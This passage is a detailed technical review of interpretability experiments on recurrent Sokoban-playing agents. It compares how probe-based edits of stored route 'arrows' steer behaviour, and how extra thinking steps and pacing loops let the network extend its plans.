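They also varied the number of squares with a direction vector from zero to three. In the simplified layout, three squares would mean adding DOWN at c and d and RIGHT at e. Adding more direction vectors raised the success rate when the edits were weak and lowered it when they were strong. These vectors are added along the long route and do not block the short one, so the improvement at low strength shows that the vectors contribute to the rerouting, although the NEVER vectors may account for most of it.

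Bush and colleagues tested how much the NEVER vectors mattered by leaving them out and adding only the direction vectors. The success rate fell for both the agent and the box, but much more for the agent. They suggest that the network plans walking paths and box routes by different mechanisms, and that it relies more on avoiding squares marked NEVER when planning walking paths.

There may be a simpler explanation in the rules of the game. Suppose that in the simplified layout the DOWN vector gets the player to step onto c. The direction edit then stops, and if the experimenter hasn't marked a and b, the short path is still available. Going back through P takes four moves to reach J, while continuing along the long path takes six, so a good player would turn round. Reversing a box is harder because the player has to get to its far side to push it back, which may take a long walk or be impossible.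 One push in the edited direction can therefore commit the box to the long route, even though one step doesn't commit the player. This could produce the observed difference even if the network plans both kinds of route in the same way.

This kind of reversal happens in handmade levels for the FAR.AI agent. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box directions for the first four steps, and the agent followed them. When the edits stopped at the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route. They report that the agent usually goes back to a better plan once they stop editing in a worse one.

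The researchers also built a level with two equally good paths. Without an edit, the FAR.AI agent walked three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the researchers edited in the arrows for one path at the first step only, the agent took that path. In the Cambridge levels the long route is worse by design, so it makes sense that the edit there has to keep blocking the short one.

### Closing a route or writing a new one

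Bush and colleagues write that the edits force the agent "to form and execute specific plans". In their talk slides, they describe the method more modestly, saying that the direction vectors encourage the agent to step onto certain squares and the NEVER vector gets it to avoid others. The difference matters because each level has only two routes. If the edit closes the short one, any reasonable pathfinding method will produce the long one. A real wall across the short route would have the same effect without writing a plan into the network.

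Even if all the edit did was close a route, the result would count against one possibility left open by the probes, that the arrows serve only to estimate future reward and play no part in choosing moves. The board itself hasn't changed. The network receives an input in which the short route is open, and a cell state altered so that the probe tends to read NEVER there, and in most of the levels its moves fit the altered cell state. For this to happen, what the probe reads, or something closely tied to it, must affect the choice of route. (The tie could be loose, since a vector that raises the probe's NEVER score may also change other information at the same square.)

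The NEVER edit may also resemble something these networks do without intervention. In the FAR.AI agent, Taufeeque and colleagues later found negative values at obstacles, which shorten an unworkable route from its blocked end and let another emerge. This doesn't establish whether the Cambridge agent has the same mechanism. If it does, the researchers would be using an existing way of rejecting routes, and the agent's ability to find the alternative would be less surprising.

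The redrawn arrows add to this evidence, because the researchers edited only one square of the long route. The new readings on the edited squares mean little, since the researchers added the probe's own weights there and then read the result with a probe. The arrows further along the long route also changed, even though the researchers added nothing there, so the network must have carried the change over from the edited squares. It would not need to do that if each arrow merely triggered the next move when the player reached it. The examples therefore support the view of Bush and colleagues that the agent behaves differently because it has formed a different plan.

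The published pictures don't quite establish that the plan leads to the moves, because they show the plan after four time steps, when the agent may already have started along the longer route. An agent already on that route will probably continue along it, so the arrows would look the same if they merely forecast its moves. Pictures from before the first move would have distinguished a plan that leads to the moves from such a forecast. It would also have helped to read the plan from an unedited layer, but these plans come from the third layer, which the researchers edited. The pictures are selected examples, so they don't show how often the whole route changes.

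The box levels without the NEVER vectors come closest to testing whether an experimenter can write in a route without closing the other. In these levels, the experimenter leaves the box's short route unmarked and only adds a direction at the start of the long one. Box edits kept more of their success without the NEVER vectors than agent edits did, which suggests that the stored box direction can redirect a push by itself. A level with three routes would test this better. The experimenter could close the shortest route and use a direction vector to choose between the other two. If the agent reliably took the chosen route, closing a route couldn't be the whole explanation.

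### The objection that the levels are too easy

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the experiment for using "200 handcrafted toy levels". (The two sets together have 400 levels, but these come from only 50 designs.) The criticism is partly fair. In a Box-Shortcut level, three of the four boxes are already next to targets, which leaves one routing problem with two known solutions. On a crowded board, a square on one box's short route may also be on another box's only route. Marking that square NEVER at every step could then prevent the agent from solving the rest of the level.

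The longer route is also almost as good as the shorter one. In the simplified layout, the four extra moves would lower the Cambridge agent's score by only 0.04 points, in a game worth up to 14. The edit therefore doesn't show that an experimenter could get the agent to make a push that loses the level, or to give up a route when the alternative would score much lower. Bush and colleagues also tried edits meant to improve the agent's play on levels that it fails without extra time to think, and some of those edits enabled it to solve them.

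Simple levels also make an edit's effect easier to judge. The researchers knew both routes beforehand, so they could say exactly what a successful edit should produce and follow its effect through a whole game. On an ordinary level with many workable solutions, it would often be unclear whether a change of route was the one they intended. The handmade levels are a reasonable test of whether the stored directions can affect behaviour at all, but a poor test of how reliably an edit works when the boxes get in each other's way.

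Taufeeque and colleagues also object that a fixed vector can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. Their method measures the current score and adds only as much as needed to reach a chosen value. They report needing this more precise method to see any effect on hard Boxoban levels, where they edited one move at a time.

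## Changing single moves on difficult levels

The FAR.AI team tested its edits on Boxoban levels not designed for the purpose. The researchers changed the stored information at one square, rather than trying to steer the agent along a whole route, and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) is the first version of this study. Taufeeque is the first author of the latest version, from May 2025, and some of its results differ from the first.

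### Raising a score to a set level

The Cambridge edit adds a probe's weights to the state, which raises the score for the chosen direction by the same amount whatever it was before. The FAR.AI edit takes the present score into account. Let $h$ be the numbers at the chosen square, $p$ the probe's weights for the direction the experimenter wants, and $a$ the score that this direction should reach. The edited numbers are

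$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; a - h \cdot p).$$

The current score is $h \cdot p$. If it is already $a$ or higher, the edit adds nothing. Otherwise, the edit adds $p / \lVert p \rVert^2$ multiplied by the shortfall, $a - h \cdot p$. This brings the score to exactly $a$, because adding $p / \lVert p \rVert^2$ once raises it by 1. No smaller change would be enough, because movement at right angles to $p$ doesn't change the score.

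Suppose the state at a square has only two numbers, $h = (1, 0)$, and that $p = (3, 4)$ and $a = 30$. The current score is $3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 = 3$, which is 27 below $a$. Since $\lVert p \rVert^2 = 25$, the edit adds $27/25 = 1.08$ times $p$, which is $(3.24, 4.32)$. The result is $h' = (4.24, 4.32)$, and its score is $12.72 + 17.28 = 30$.

Adding $p$ outright would give $(4, 4)$ and a score of 28, which is almost the same. But the two methods come apart at other starting scores:

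| Score before the edit | After adding $p$ | After the FAR.AI edit, $a = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 |
| 29 | 54 | 30 |
| 40 | 65 | 40 |

A score of 5 may be too low to override the direction already planned by the network, while a score of 54 moves the state much further from normal than necessary.

The team also set the scores of the other directions to zero. For a direction with weights $q$, subtracting $\frac{h \cdot q}{\lVert q \rVert^2}\,q$ from $h$ does this. If $q = (4, -3)$ in the example, its score starts at 4, and after both changes the state is $(3.6, 4.8)$, which scores 30 for $p$ and 0 for $q$. Neither change affects the other score here because $p$ and $q$ are at right angles; otherwise, correcting one score would also shift the other.

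The experimenter still has to choose $a$. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best for each probe, which was 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. A high value could still make the agent act at random. The formula evens out the differences between squares but doesn't guarantee that the edited state resembles one the network produces by itself.

### How often the edits worked

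The researchers trained the probes on hard levels but drew the test positions from the first 1,000 levels of the medium validation set. They report two success rates. The average rate is how often the agent did what the edit indicated, across about 24,000 data points. The best-case rate covers about 8,000. For box directions, it counts a position as a success if an edit to any of the three directions the box didn't take would have worked.

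They also tested the probes for the next box that the agent will move and the next target that will receive a box, with $a$ set to 40 and 30. These are the results in the latest version:

| Probe used for the edit | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

An earlier version gives 43.7% and 77.8% for box directions, but its figures for the other probes are the same as here. Taufeeque and colleagues use the 82.5% figure for comparison in their later work on path channels.

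The team introduced the best-case rate because some alternative directions would ruin the level, and the agent tends not to follow those edits. This is sensible, but allowing three attempts also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each agent-direction edit had an independent 7.1% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed in 19.8% of positions. The reported 20.7% is barely higher, so the best-case rate adds little information beyond the average.

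For boxes, the same calculation gives 87.0%, somewhat above the reported 82.5%, so failures seem to cluster in certain positions where none of the alternatives works. For an experimenter who wants to send a box in one particular direction, the relevant figure is the average, which is about half.

The box edits' success rate of one half is still substantial. An agent choosing at random among its four moves would make any particular one about a quarter of the time, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain this result. The agent-direction edits succeeded much less often, and probably left the agent's own choice in place most of the time.

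The next-box probe has a slightly better F1 than the agent-direction probe, but edits with it worked even less often. This is why reading a signal and using it for control need separate tests. The order of the boxes may follow from the stored routes and the player's position, in which case the probe reads a by-product and changing that by-product does nothing. Or the signal may matter but be hard to change alone, because the agent would also need a new walking route to the other box.

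### Why an edit fails

Some edits fail in a way that looks like good play by the agent. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observed that the agent doesn't follow an edit if doing so would push a box against a wall and leave the box unable to reach a target.

The network may work out the consequences of the edited push and reject it, but a wall could also produce a local signal that cancels the arrow pointing at it, with no prediction involved. The team also didn't report how many failed edits would have caused a deadlock. It had an A\* solver, so it could have checked which edited pushes left the level solvable and reported the success rate for those alone. The best-case rate is a rough substitute, since it also leaves out failures that have nothing to do with deadlocks.

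Other edits fail because the agent goes back to a better plan. In the nearly empty level, the agent dropped the edited box route for one with fewer turns. In the level with two equally good walking paths, an edit at the first step alone settled the agent's choice, probably because there was no better path to return to.

The old direction may even return before the agent acts, during the nine layer computations that precede each move.

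Changing one arrow can contradict the rest of the stored plan. Suppose the network plans to push a box right along three squares and then up to a target, and the experimenter changes the arrow under the box from RIGHT to UP. The next two squares to the right still have arrows leading to the target, but the square above the box may have none, so the edited arrow may lead nowhere. The team suspects that this kind of contradiction caused some of its failures.

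Editing the agent's own direction was enough to choose between the two equal walking paths. But when the researchers built a similar level with two equally good routes for a box, agent-direction edits no longer worked, while box-direction edits did. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on box directions, and uses agent directions when the box directions don't determine what to do next.

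This fits the rules of the game, because once the network has settled on pushing a box left, the agent has to step left, whatever its separately stored path indicates. A test that includes many pushes will therefore underestimate how much the stored path matters when the agent is only walking. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their later edits of the agent's path have this problem, because they included moves that push a box.

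They also attribute the low success rates to the probes. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan, and changing those may have no effect on the moves. When they edited the relevant channels directly, the success rates rose to 86.3% for boxes and 53.2% for the agent. Much of the agent-direction probe's poor result therefore came from the probe itself and is not evidence that the network lacks a usable walking plan.

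### The two teams' tests compared

The Cambridge success rates are higher, reaching 98.8% for walking and 80.6% for boxes, but they measure something else:

| | Cambridge test | FAR.AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handmade, with two known routes | Medium Boxoban levels |
| Squares edited | The short route and the start of the long one | One |
| State edited | Cell state of one layer | Hidden and cell states that the probe reads |
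| Size of edit | Fixed | Adjusted to the present score |
| Agent-direction label | Direction of entering a square | Direction of leaving a square |
| Success | Agent solves the level by the long route | Agent makes the edited move |

The Cambridge researchers required the agent to solve a level by a chosen route, which is much stricter than the FAR.AI team's requirement of one chosen move. But they also gave the agent far more help, by marking the competing route as unused at every step and always choosing a good route. The FAR.AI team left the competing plan in place and included directions that no competent player would choose.

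The agent-direction results differ most, with at least 90% in every layer for the Cambridge agent and an average of 7.1% for the FAR.AI agent. Part of this gap probably arises because the player in the Cambridge test levels first has to walk to the boxes, and the FAR.AI team found that agent directions have an influence when the player is walking. The labels also differ, since the FAR.AI label puts the arrow for the next step on the player's own square, while the Cambridge label puts it on the square the player is about to enter.

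The NEVER vectors along the short route probably account for even more. Without them, the Cambridge success rate fell much further for walking than for boxes. That version is closer to the FAR.AI test, which also does not edit the old route. In both, editing a box direction works better than editing a walking direction, so the two agents may be more alike than the headline percentages suggest.

Each team has a good case for its own design. Bush and colleagues wanted to change behaviour over whole games because a plan is supposed to govern more than the next move, and a single changed move can't show that it does. If a network kept a separate record of its next action, overwriting that record would pass the FAR.AI test even if the network had no plan beyond that action. This is a real possibility for edits in general, since the FAR.AI agent has four channels in its top layer that hold the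 next action. The objection is weaker for the box-direction probe because it was trained to read pushes that may be many steps away, but the test checks only the immediate effect.

The FAR.AI team argues that control in a tidy level may not carry over to a crowded one. The team took its positions from ordinary play, so its 49.3% average estimates how often an edit works when an experimenter picks a box and a direction without first arranging the board. The Cambridge experiment provides no comparable estimate because its designers chose levels in which the edited route would work.

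In another Cambridge experiment, Bush and colleagues built 200 "Cutoff" levels from 25 designs. In each level, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Without extra time to think, the agent solved none of the 200 levels.

The researchers tried to get the agent to solve these levels with very small edits. One version added an agent-direction vector at the corridor's mouth, representing the player walking in. Another added a box-direction vector under the near box, pointing it out of the way, and a third combined the two. They repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved the near box, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level. They added no NEVER vectors, so the agent could still make the bad push.

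The success of these edits depended on the layer. In the second layer, the agent-direction edit was highly successful, while the box-direction edit did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box-direction edit worked much better than the agent-direction edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or between the second and third, and that it can still update box routes in the third. If that is right, an agent-direction edit in the third layer comes too late to change the planned push.

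## What extra thinking steps do to the plan

The Cambridge agent fails all 200 Cutoff levels when it plays normally, but it solves the vast majority of them if the experimenters first hold it still for a few steps. During each of these thinking steps, the network receives the same board, runs its three ticks and carries its memory forward, while the experimenters discard the move it chooses. Its weights don't change, so the only difference is the extra computation before its first move.

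Guez and colleagues introduced this test in 2019. They replaced up to the first ten moves of five trained DRC networks with an action that does nothing. Each network played the same 5,000 medium levels, and the pause raised the share solved by about 5%. A simpler LSTM network, whose memory is a flat list of numbers rather than a board-shaped grid, did not improve.

Guez and colleagues concluded that DRC had learned a strategy that it computes and refines through repeated identical steps, as a planning algorithm would. That is reasonable, but the gain from extra thinking steps by itself shows only that the network hasn't finished computing when it has to make its first move. A network that needed several ticks just to register where the walls are would gain too.

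### Levels gained and lost

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI found nearly the same effect in their own agent. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium validation levels by 4.7%, and the rate dropped slightly with more than 16. Their later paper on path channels reports the same gain for ten repetitions of the first board. Six steps add 18 ticks to the three that normally precede the first move, so the network does seven times as much computation before moving. The Cambridge agent also solved more medium and hard levels, in samples of 1,000 each, when Bush and colleagues gave it up to five thinking steps.

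The 4.7% is a net figure, because the pause also costs the FAR.AI agent some levels. Taufeeque and colleagues compared its results with six thinking steps and with none:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, previously failed | 6.87% |
| Failed, previously solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher score | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same score | 50.16% |
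| Solved both times, with a lower score | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

Overall, the agent solves 76.6% of the levels without the pause and 81.3% with it. The pause lets the agent solve about 29% of the levels it would otherwise fail, but makes it fail about 3% of those it would otherwise solve.

The spoiled levels suggest that some of the rescues are also luck. A pause changes the state in which the agent starts to move, and when the agent is almost evenly split between two first pushes, almost any change could affect which one it chooses. But if luck were the whole effect, losses would probably be about as common as gains, and there are three times as many gains. On levels that the agent solves both with and without the pause, the pause also raised the score more than three times as often as it lowered it.

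Three medium levels illustrate the different outcomes. In the first, the agent without a pause pushes one box a square to the right. Then, while trying to get a second box to its target, it cuts off a third box from its own target and can no longer solve the level. With six thinking steps, it takes the second box to its target first, which leaves room for the others. In the second level, the agent succeeds either way, but without the pause it walks back and forth several times before touching a box, a habit the next section covers. In the third, the agent's solution is longer with the pause because it starts with a different box and has to backtrack to reach the rest.

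Nobody has explained why the FAR.AI agent loses some of its gain when the pauses are very long. Receiving the same board twenty times may put the network in an unfamiliar state, since the agent had no waiting action in training and the board would usually have changed from one step to the next. The fading of the Cambridge agent's arrows on some boards with no player may be related. The FAR.AI agent therefore doesn't behave like a search program whose answer never gets worse with more running time.

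### The first box goes home too early

To find the mistake that extra thinking steps prevent, Taufeeque and colleagues picked out the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, and recorded when each box reached a target. Without the thinking steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than on an average level. With them, it no longer pushed the box too early.

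This looks like greedy behavior. Pushing a box onto a target earns a point immediately, while blocking another box reduces the agent's reward only much later, when it fails to collect the 10 points for finishing the level. The agent does learn to weigh that later loss, but it can do so only if its internal state already contains the other box's route when it has to decide.

Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the agent uses the pause to form a more complete solution, and not only to postpone a bad push. Even without the pause, the first box takes more than six steps on average to reach a target, so by then the agent has already had at least as many ticks as the pause would add. The unaided agent seems to get much of its computation too late, after it has started to carry out a half-finished plan.

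The team's summary of the research adds that, on the rescued levels, the first three boxes all arrive later and the fourth arrives sooner. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) present this as the agent giving up quick rewards for a faster finish. The delay of the first three boxes supports that reading, but the earlier arrival of the fourth adds little, because the agent failed all of these levels without the pause. A level ends when all four boxes are on targets, so a failed game normally has no arrival time for the last box, and almost any solved game will look faster by comparison.

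The FAR.AI team also grouped the medium levels by the fewest thinking steps the agent needed to solve them. Levels that needed more steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, as calculated by A\*. This would be expected if the pause lets the network extend its routes, because a longer solution has more route to fill in. But the result doesn't strongly favor this explanation, since longer levels are also harder in other ways, and the number of thinking steps doesn't track how much searching A\* has to do.

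### The plan during the pause

Probes can show whether the stored plan changes while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues gave the Cambridge agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 games and used their 1x1 probes to read its arrows after each of the 15 ticks. They compared the arrows with what the agent and the boxes later did.

The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both the agent's path and the box routes. During ordinary play, a rising score needn't mean that the plan has improved, because fewer moves remain as the game goes on and the rest of the game becomes easier to predict. Measuring during a pause avoids this problem, because nothing on the board moves and the correct answer for every square stays the same.

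The FAR.AI agent shows the same development. Taufeeque and colleagues used their box-direction probe to trace each chain of arrows that starts at a box, then added up the chains' lengths. They also counted the squares where the probe predicted a push. Both totals and the F1 score rose during the thinking steps. The improvement also took place between the three ticks of a single step, so the network can continue working on its plan without a new view of the board.

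The rising F1 score alone shows that the plan settles, but not that it gets better. The score measures how well the arrows match the agent's later behaviour, which starts from the state at the end of the pause. Suppose a network's arrows drifted at random from one tick to the next, and the agent then followed whichever arrows it had when the pause ended. The arrows at the fifteenth tick would still match its moves better than those at the first, because they would have had less time to drift before the agent moved.

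The score may also start low because the probes were trained on third-tick states. At the first tick, the network's memory has only begun to fill, so the probes may decode it inaccurately.

Both agents solve more levels with the extra steps, which suggests that their plans improve rather than only settle. The F1 score alone doesn't distinguish between the two. The plans also get longer, which makes random drift less likely because it shows that the network is adding to its routes. Together, these measurements are good evidence that the network uses the pause to extend and correct its plan. However, they are averages, so they don't show whether the levels where plans improve most are the ones that the agent solves only with the pause. The researchers could have tested this by comparing plan improvement with success on each level.

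### A push that seals a corridor

Bush and colleagues built a set of levels to examine how the time is used. These follow the same scheme as the Cutoff levels, with one box at the entrance of a corridor and another at its far end, as in this simplified layout (not one of the published levels):

```
.  .  .  #  #  #  #  #
.  P  N  x  1  2  F  y
.  .  .  #  #  #  #  #
.  .  .  #  #  #  #  #
```

P is the player, N is the near box, F is the far box, and x and y are the targets. If the player steps right, N slides onto x and the player earns a point. But N now blocks the only way into the corridor, and the player can't pull it out. The player can no longer reach F, so the level is deadlocked after one move.

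To solve the level, the player has to walk around to the square above N, push N down, go into the corridor and push F onto y. Then the player has to come back out, get below N, push it back up and push it right onto x.

The two courses of action need different arrows at the start:

| Square | Arrows for the tempting push | Arrows for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| N | player RIGHT, box RIGHT | player DOWN, box DOWN |
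| x | player NEVER | player RIGHT |
| 1 and 2 | player NEVER | player RIGHT |
| F | player NEVER, box NEVER | player RIGHT, box RIGHT |

If the player pushes the near box onto square x first, they can never walk through x to the far box. An arrow for the player already stored at x, the next square, could therefore steer the network away from that push. But that arrow belongs to the path to the far box, and if the network builds this path backward from the far box, a square or so at a time, the arrow at x is one of the last to appear.

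This implies that the agent should need more time for longer corridors, a prediction the researchers could test without looking inside the network. Bush and colleagues made eight designs, each with corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, and rotated and reflected them. They report 80 levels of each length, although eight designs in eight orientations would give only 64. The longest corridors have to bend to fit on the board.

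They then gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps and noted how many it needed to solve at least half the levels of each length:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the second length as 4, but the researchers built the levels with corridors of length 6.)

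The agent needed about one more thinking step for every four squares added to the corridor. Because the researchers could only add whole steps, the speed may not be exactly four squares per step. If the time needed grows in proportion to the corridor's length, plus a fixed amount for noticing the conflict and changing the push, then speeds between about 3.5 and 6 squares per step, or between one and two squares per tick, could produce the same table.

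The network's structure allows for this speed. A signal moves at most one square in each layer, so it can travel up to three squares per tick, or nine per step. Pooled averages and maximums spread information faster, but they don't preserve positions on the board. The corridor result is well below that limit. If the agent had handled corridors of length 14 as quickly as those of length 2, that would have seriously undermined the idea of a growing route.

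The success rates alone don't show that a planned path is spreading along the corridor. A cruder signal, meaning something like "unfinished box this way", could spread from the far end at the same speed and have the same effect at the entrance. Longer corridors might also be rarer in training, which would make these levels harder for reasons unrelated to distance. A useful control would have been to keep the corridor but remove the far box and its target. The tempting push would then be correct, and the agent should make it however many thinking steps it takes first.

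The probe's pictures help decide between these possibilities. Bush and colleagues published five examples with corridors of length 14. In each, after the third tick, the agent's arrows lead straight into the near box, which matches the move it makes without thinking steps. Over the following steps, the arrows for the player's path extend backward from the far box toward the entrance. When they reach the target at the entrance, the arrow at the near box changes, and the agent plans to push that box out of the way. The agent fails all five levels without thinking steps and solves them all with five thinking steps.

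These are selected examples, and some other signal could be spreading alongside the arrows in the pictures. Still, the behaviour and the pictures indicate the same direction of growth, which fits what the network would need for a solution. The FAR.AI agent also has weights that lengthen routes in both directions, so at least one DRC network has a mechanism of the right kind.

### Editing in the result of thinking

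If the pause works by bringing an arrow to the corridor's entrance, an experimenter should be able to put the arrow there directly, without the pause. The edits in the Cutoff levels were meant to do this.

In the simplified layout, the agent-only edit would be "player RIGHT" at x. This supplies the last piece of the path that extra thinking steps would have produced, but the network must still compute that the near box must not go there. The box-only edit would be "box DOWN" at N, which supplies the box's direction but not the reason for it.

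The success of the agent-only edit in the second layer is the more interesting result, because nothing in that edit concerns the near box. The experimenter adds information that the player will walk through x, and the agent responds by pushing a box on a different square in a different direction, so the network must connect the player's path to the box push. The edits stop as soon as the near box moves, and the agent has to complete the rest of the level by itself.

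The Cutoff levels also address a weakness of the experiment with long and short routes, in which the edit might have worked only by closing the short route. In these levels, the push that earns an immediate reward stays open, and the agent has to give it up to follow the edit.

The suggestion that the network checks its plans for conflicts in or just after the second layer explains the results of the agent-only edit better than those of the box-only edit. It doesn't directly explain why writing a box direction into the second layer does no better than random vectors. The 1x1 probes read box routes best in that layer, and box edits there rerouted boxes in 72.7% of the levels with a long and a short route. One difference is that those edits also suppressed the competing route. In a Cutoff level, the added "box DOWN" competes with a "box RIGHT" that leads straight to a target and is, judged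 locally, the better choice. If the network hasn't yet registered the far box's path, it may restore the direction that the edit was meant to replace.

Distance from the output may also matter, since a changed box direction in the third layer can affect the next action before the rest of the network corrects it. An arrow at x does not concern the next action and needs further computation to have any effect. There was some time for that computation, because the third layer feeds into the first at the following tick and the experimenters repeated the edit at every tick. The agent-only edit still did relatively badly, which suggests that the network makes little use of the third layer's agent path when it revises its box routes. This is a guess about one agent from one set of edits, and testing it would require following the edited information from layer to layer.

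Despite these uncertainties, the corridor and Cutoff experiments support each other well. The agent changes its push when its own arrows reach the entrance in the corridor experiment, and also when an experimenter puts one there in the Cutoff experiment. The Cutoff result makes it harder to dismiss the spreading arrows as a by-product of some other effect of the pause.

### When the ability appears in training

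The network cannot use extra thinking time at the start of training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the Cambridge agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, one fifth of the total. They trained new probes on each copy's own games, because the labels depend on how that copy plays. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy failed normally but solved with five thinking steps.

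The two measurements rose together in all three layers. Copies gained little from the pause when the probes read their arrows poorly, and much more when the arrows were clearly readable. The researchers also measured how much the F1 score increased between the first and fifteenth ticks of the pause. This measure is more relevant because a network could store a plan without being able to improve it. The increase also appeared early and correlated with the gain in solved levels.

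The agent began to benefit from extra thinking steps at about the same time as its arrows became readable, which is consistent with the hypothesis. A long gap between the two could have counted against the hypothesis. If the benefit had come much earlier, something other than the arrows would have to explain it, at least at that stage, while arrows that were readable long before the benefit appeared could have been serving some other purpose.

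But almost everything about a network improves in the first part of training, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated. The agent's estimate of future reward presumably became more accurate over these 50 million steps, and its success rate also rose, so the same kind of graph could link the benefit from thinking to either of them. The 50 copies are also not independent evidence, because they all come from one training run. The case would be far stronger if Bush and colleagues had trained ten agents and found that the arrows and the benefit always appeared together, early in some agents and late in others.

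The two measurements could also rise for separate reasons. An untrained agent wanders, so its future path is hard to predict from anything, and its probes will score badly even if it has some kind of plan. As it learns to play sensibly, its behaviour becomes more regular and the score rises. Comparing each copy's score with that of a probe trained on the raw board would help to separate this effect from the development of a plan. The count of rescued levels, as Bush and colleagues describe it, doesn't subtract the levels that the agent solves without the pause but fails with it. In the fully trained FAR.AI agent, that subtraction removes about a third of the apparent gain, and it could matter more for an agent whose play is still erratic.

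A direct test would be to reset the arrows to their original values after every thinking step during the pause and leave the rest of the state alone. If the benefit disappeared, it would have to depend on changes to the arrows. The Cutoff edits do the converse by supplying an arrow without the pause, so they are stronger evidence about cause and effect than the correlation is.

The FAR.AI team followed its agent for much longer. It measured the benefit as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the total, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed level on the hard Boxoban levels but slowly declined on the medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had already described this decline in the first version of the study.

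The benefit may decline partly because the agent has fewer failures left to fix. It failed more than half of the medium validation levels after 100 million steps of training, but less than a quarter by the end. The share of failures that the pause turns into successes would be a fairer measure for comparing stages of training. The agent has more room to improve on the hard levels, which could be why the benefit lasts there.

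Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the agent gets better at judging when a medium-difficulty level needs more thought. A forced pause helps less when an agent already takes the time it needs, and this agent had found a way to do so even though it had no action for standing still.

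## Walking in circles to gain computation time

In one medium level, the FAR.AI agent walks back and forth, crossing two squares twice before it touches a box. When given six thinking steps, it goes straight to a box and finishes sooner. In their 2024 post, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the walk to people pacing when deep in thought and wrote that the agent seemed to be "buying time".

The network runs three ticks at every step, whatever the agent does, so walking a four-step loop gives it 12 more ticks before it pushes a box. Walking without pushing can always be undone, and a loop ends with the player and all the boxes where they were, but each step takes 0.1 points off the score. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that training reinforces pacing because of the extra ticks. Guez and colleagues had expected extra thinking time to matter most where a wrong decision can't be undone.

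The loops could instead be accidents. An agent with an unfinished plan might set off toward one box, then turn back when a route for another box becomes stronger. In the level with two equally good paths, the agent may have used its six-step detour to settle its plan, or it may have switched plans halfway.

### When a loop is worth its cost

The training settings let us estimate how useful a loop has to be. They discount later rewards by a factor of $\gamma = 0.97$ per step, so a reward that arrives four steps later counts for about 11% less.

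Suppose the agent has a chance $p$ of solving a level and would finish at step $T$. If it fails, it pays 0.1 points per step until time runs out, which comes to about $0.1/(1-0.97) \approx 3.3$ discounted points. If it succeeds, it earns 10 points and stops paying. Leaving aside the rewards for individual boxes, and treating the time limit as distant, its expected return is about

$$-3.3 + 13.3\,p\,\gamma^{T}.$$

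A loop of $N$ steps that raises the chance of success to $p'$ changes this to $-3.3 + 13.3\,p'\gamma^{T+N}$. The loop therefore pays only if

$$p'\gamma^{N} > p.$$

If the agent has a 50% chance of solving a level, a four-step loop has to raise that chance to at least 57% to make up for the delay. If the chance is already above 89%, no improvement is enough unless the better plan also shortens the rest of the solution. The fully trained agent solves nearly every level of the kind it trained on, so pacing at the start of all of them would lose reward. If training favours pacing at all, it should do so on levels where the agent's plan is poor.

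Hanna and Corrado (2025) analyse the same trade-off in general terms in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* In their model, an agent can take a "thought action", which changes its internal state but not its surroundings and earns no reward. They prove that an optimal agent never takes one, because it already knows the best move and would only delay its reward. An imperfect agent can gain from a thought action if it then acts well enough to make up for the delay.

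In their example, an agent is in a row of ten positions with a goal at one end. It starts with a bad default behaviour and a good one that it can switch to by thinking. It first learns to think before walking to the goal. With more training, it stops thinking when it is near the goal, and eventually it stops thinking altogether because its default behaviour has become just as good.

Hanna and Corrado's result explains how a habit that incurs a penalty can persist through training that rewards only the score, though they don't discuss pacing in Sokoban. The FAR.AI agent is still far from optimal on hard levels, so it can still gain from extra ticks of computation.

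### The plan at the start of a loop

To find loops, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for sequences of steps that start and end in the same game state. After removing loops that visited the same states as another loop, they had 13,702 on the medium validation levels. Most begin in the first five steps of a game, while the plan is still forming. This timing suggests that the loops are related to planning, although an undecided agent might also turn back most often at the start.

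The researchers then used the box-direction probe to read the plan during loops on hard levels. For comparison, they took steps from the same points in other games, where the agent was not in a loop:

| Hard levels | In a loop | Outside a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plan accuracy (F1) at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Gain in plan length per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

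The 17-point gap in the top row fits selective pacing, since the agent tends to loop when its plan is poor. However, the comparison matches games by time step, not by difficulty. The levels where the agent loops may be harder, and an agent with a poor plan might also walk in circles because it doesn't know where to go.

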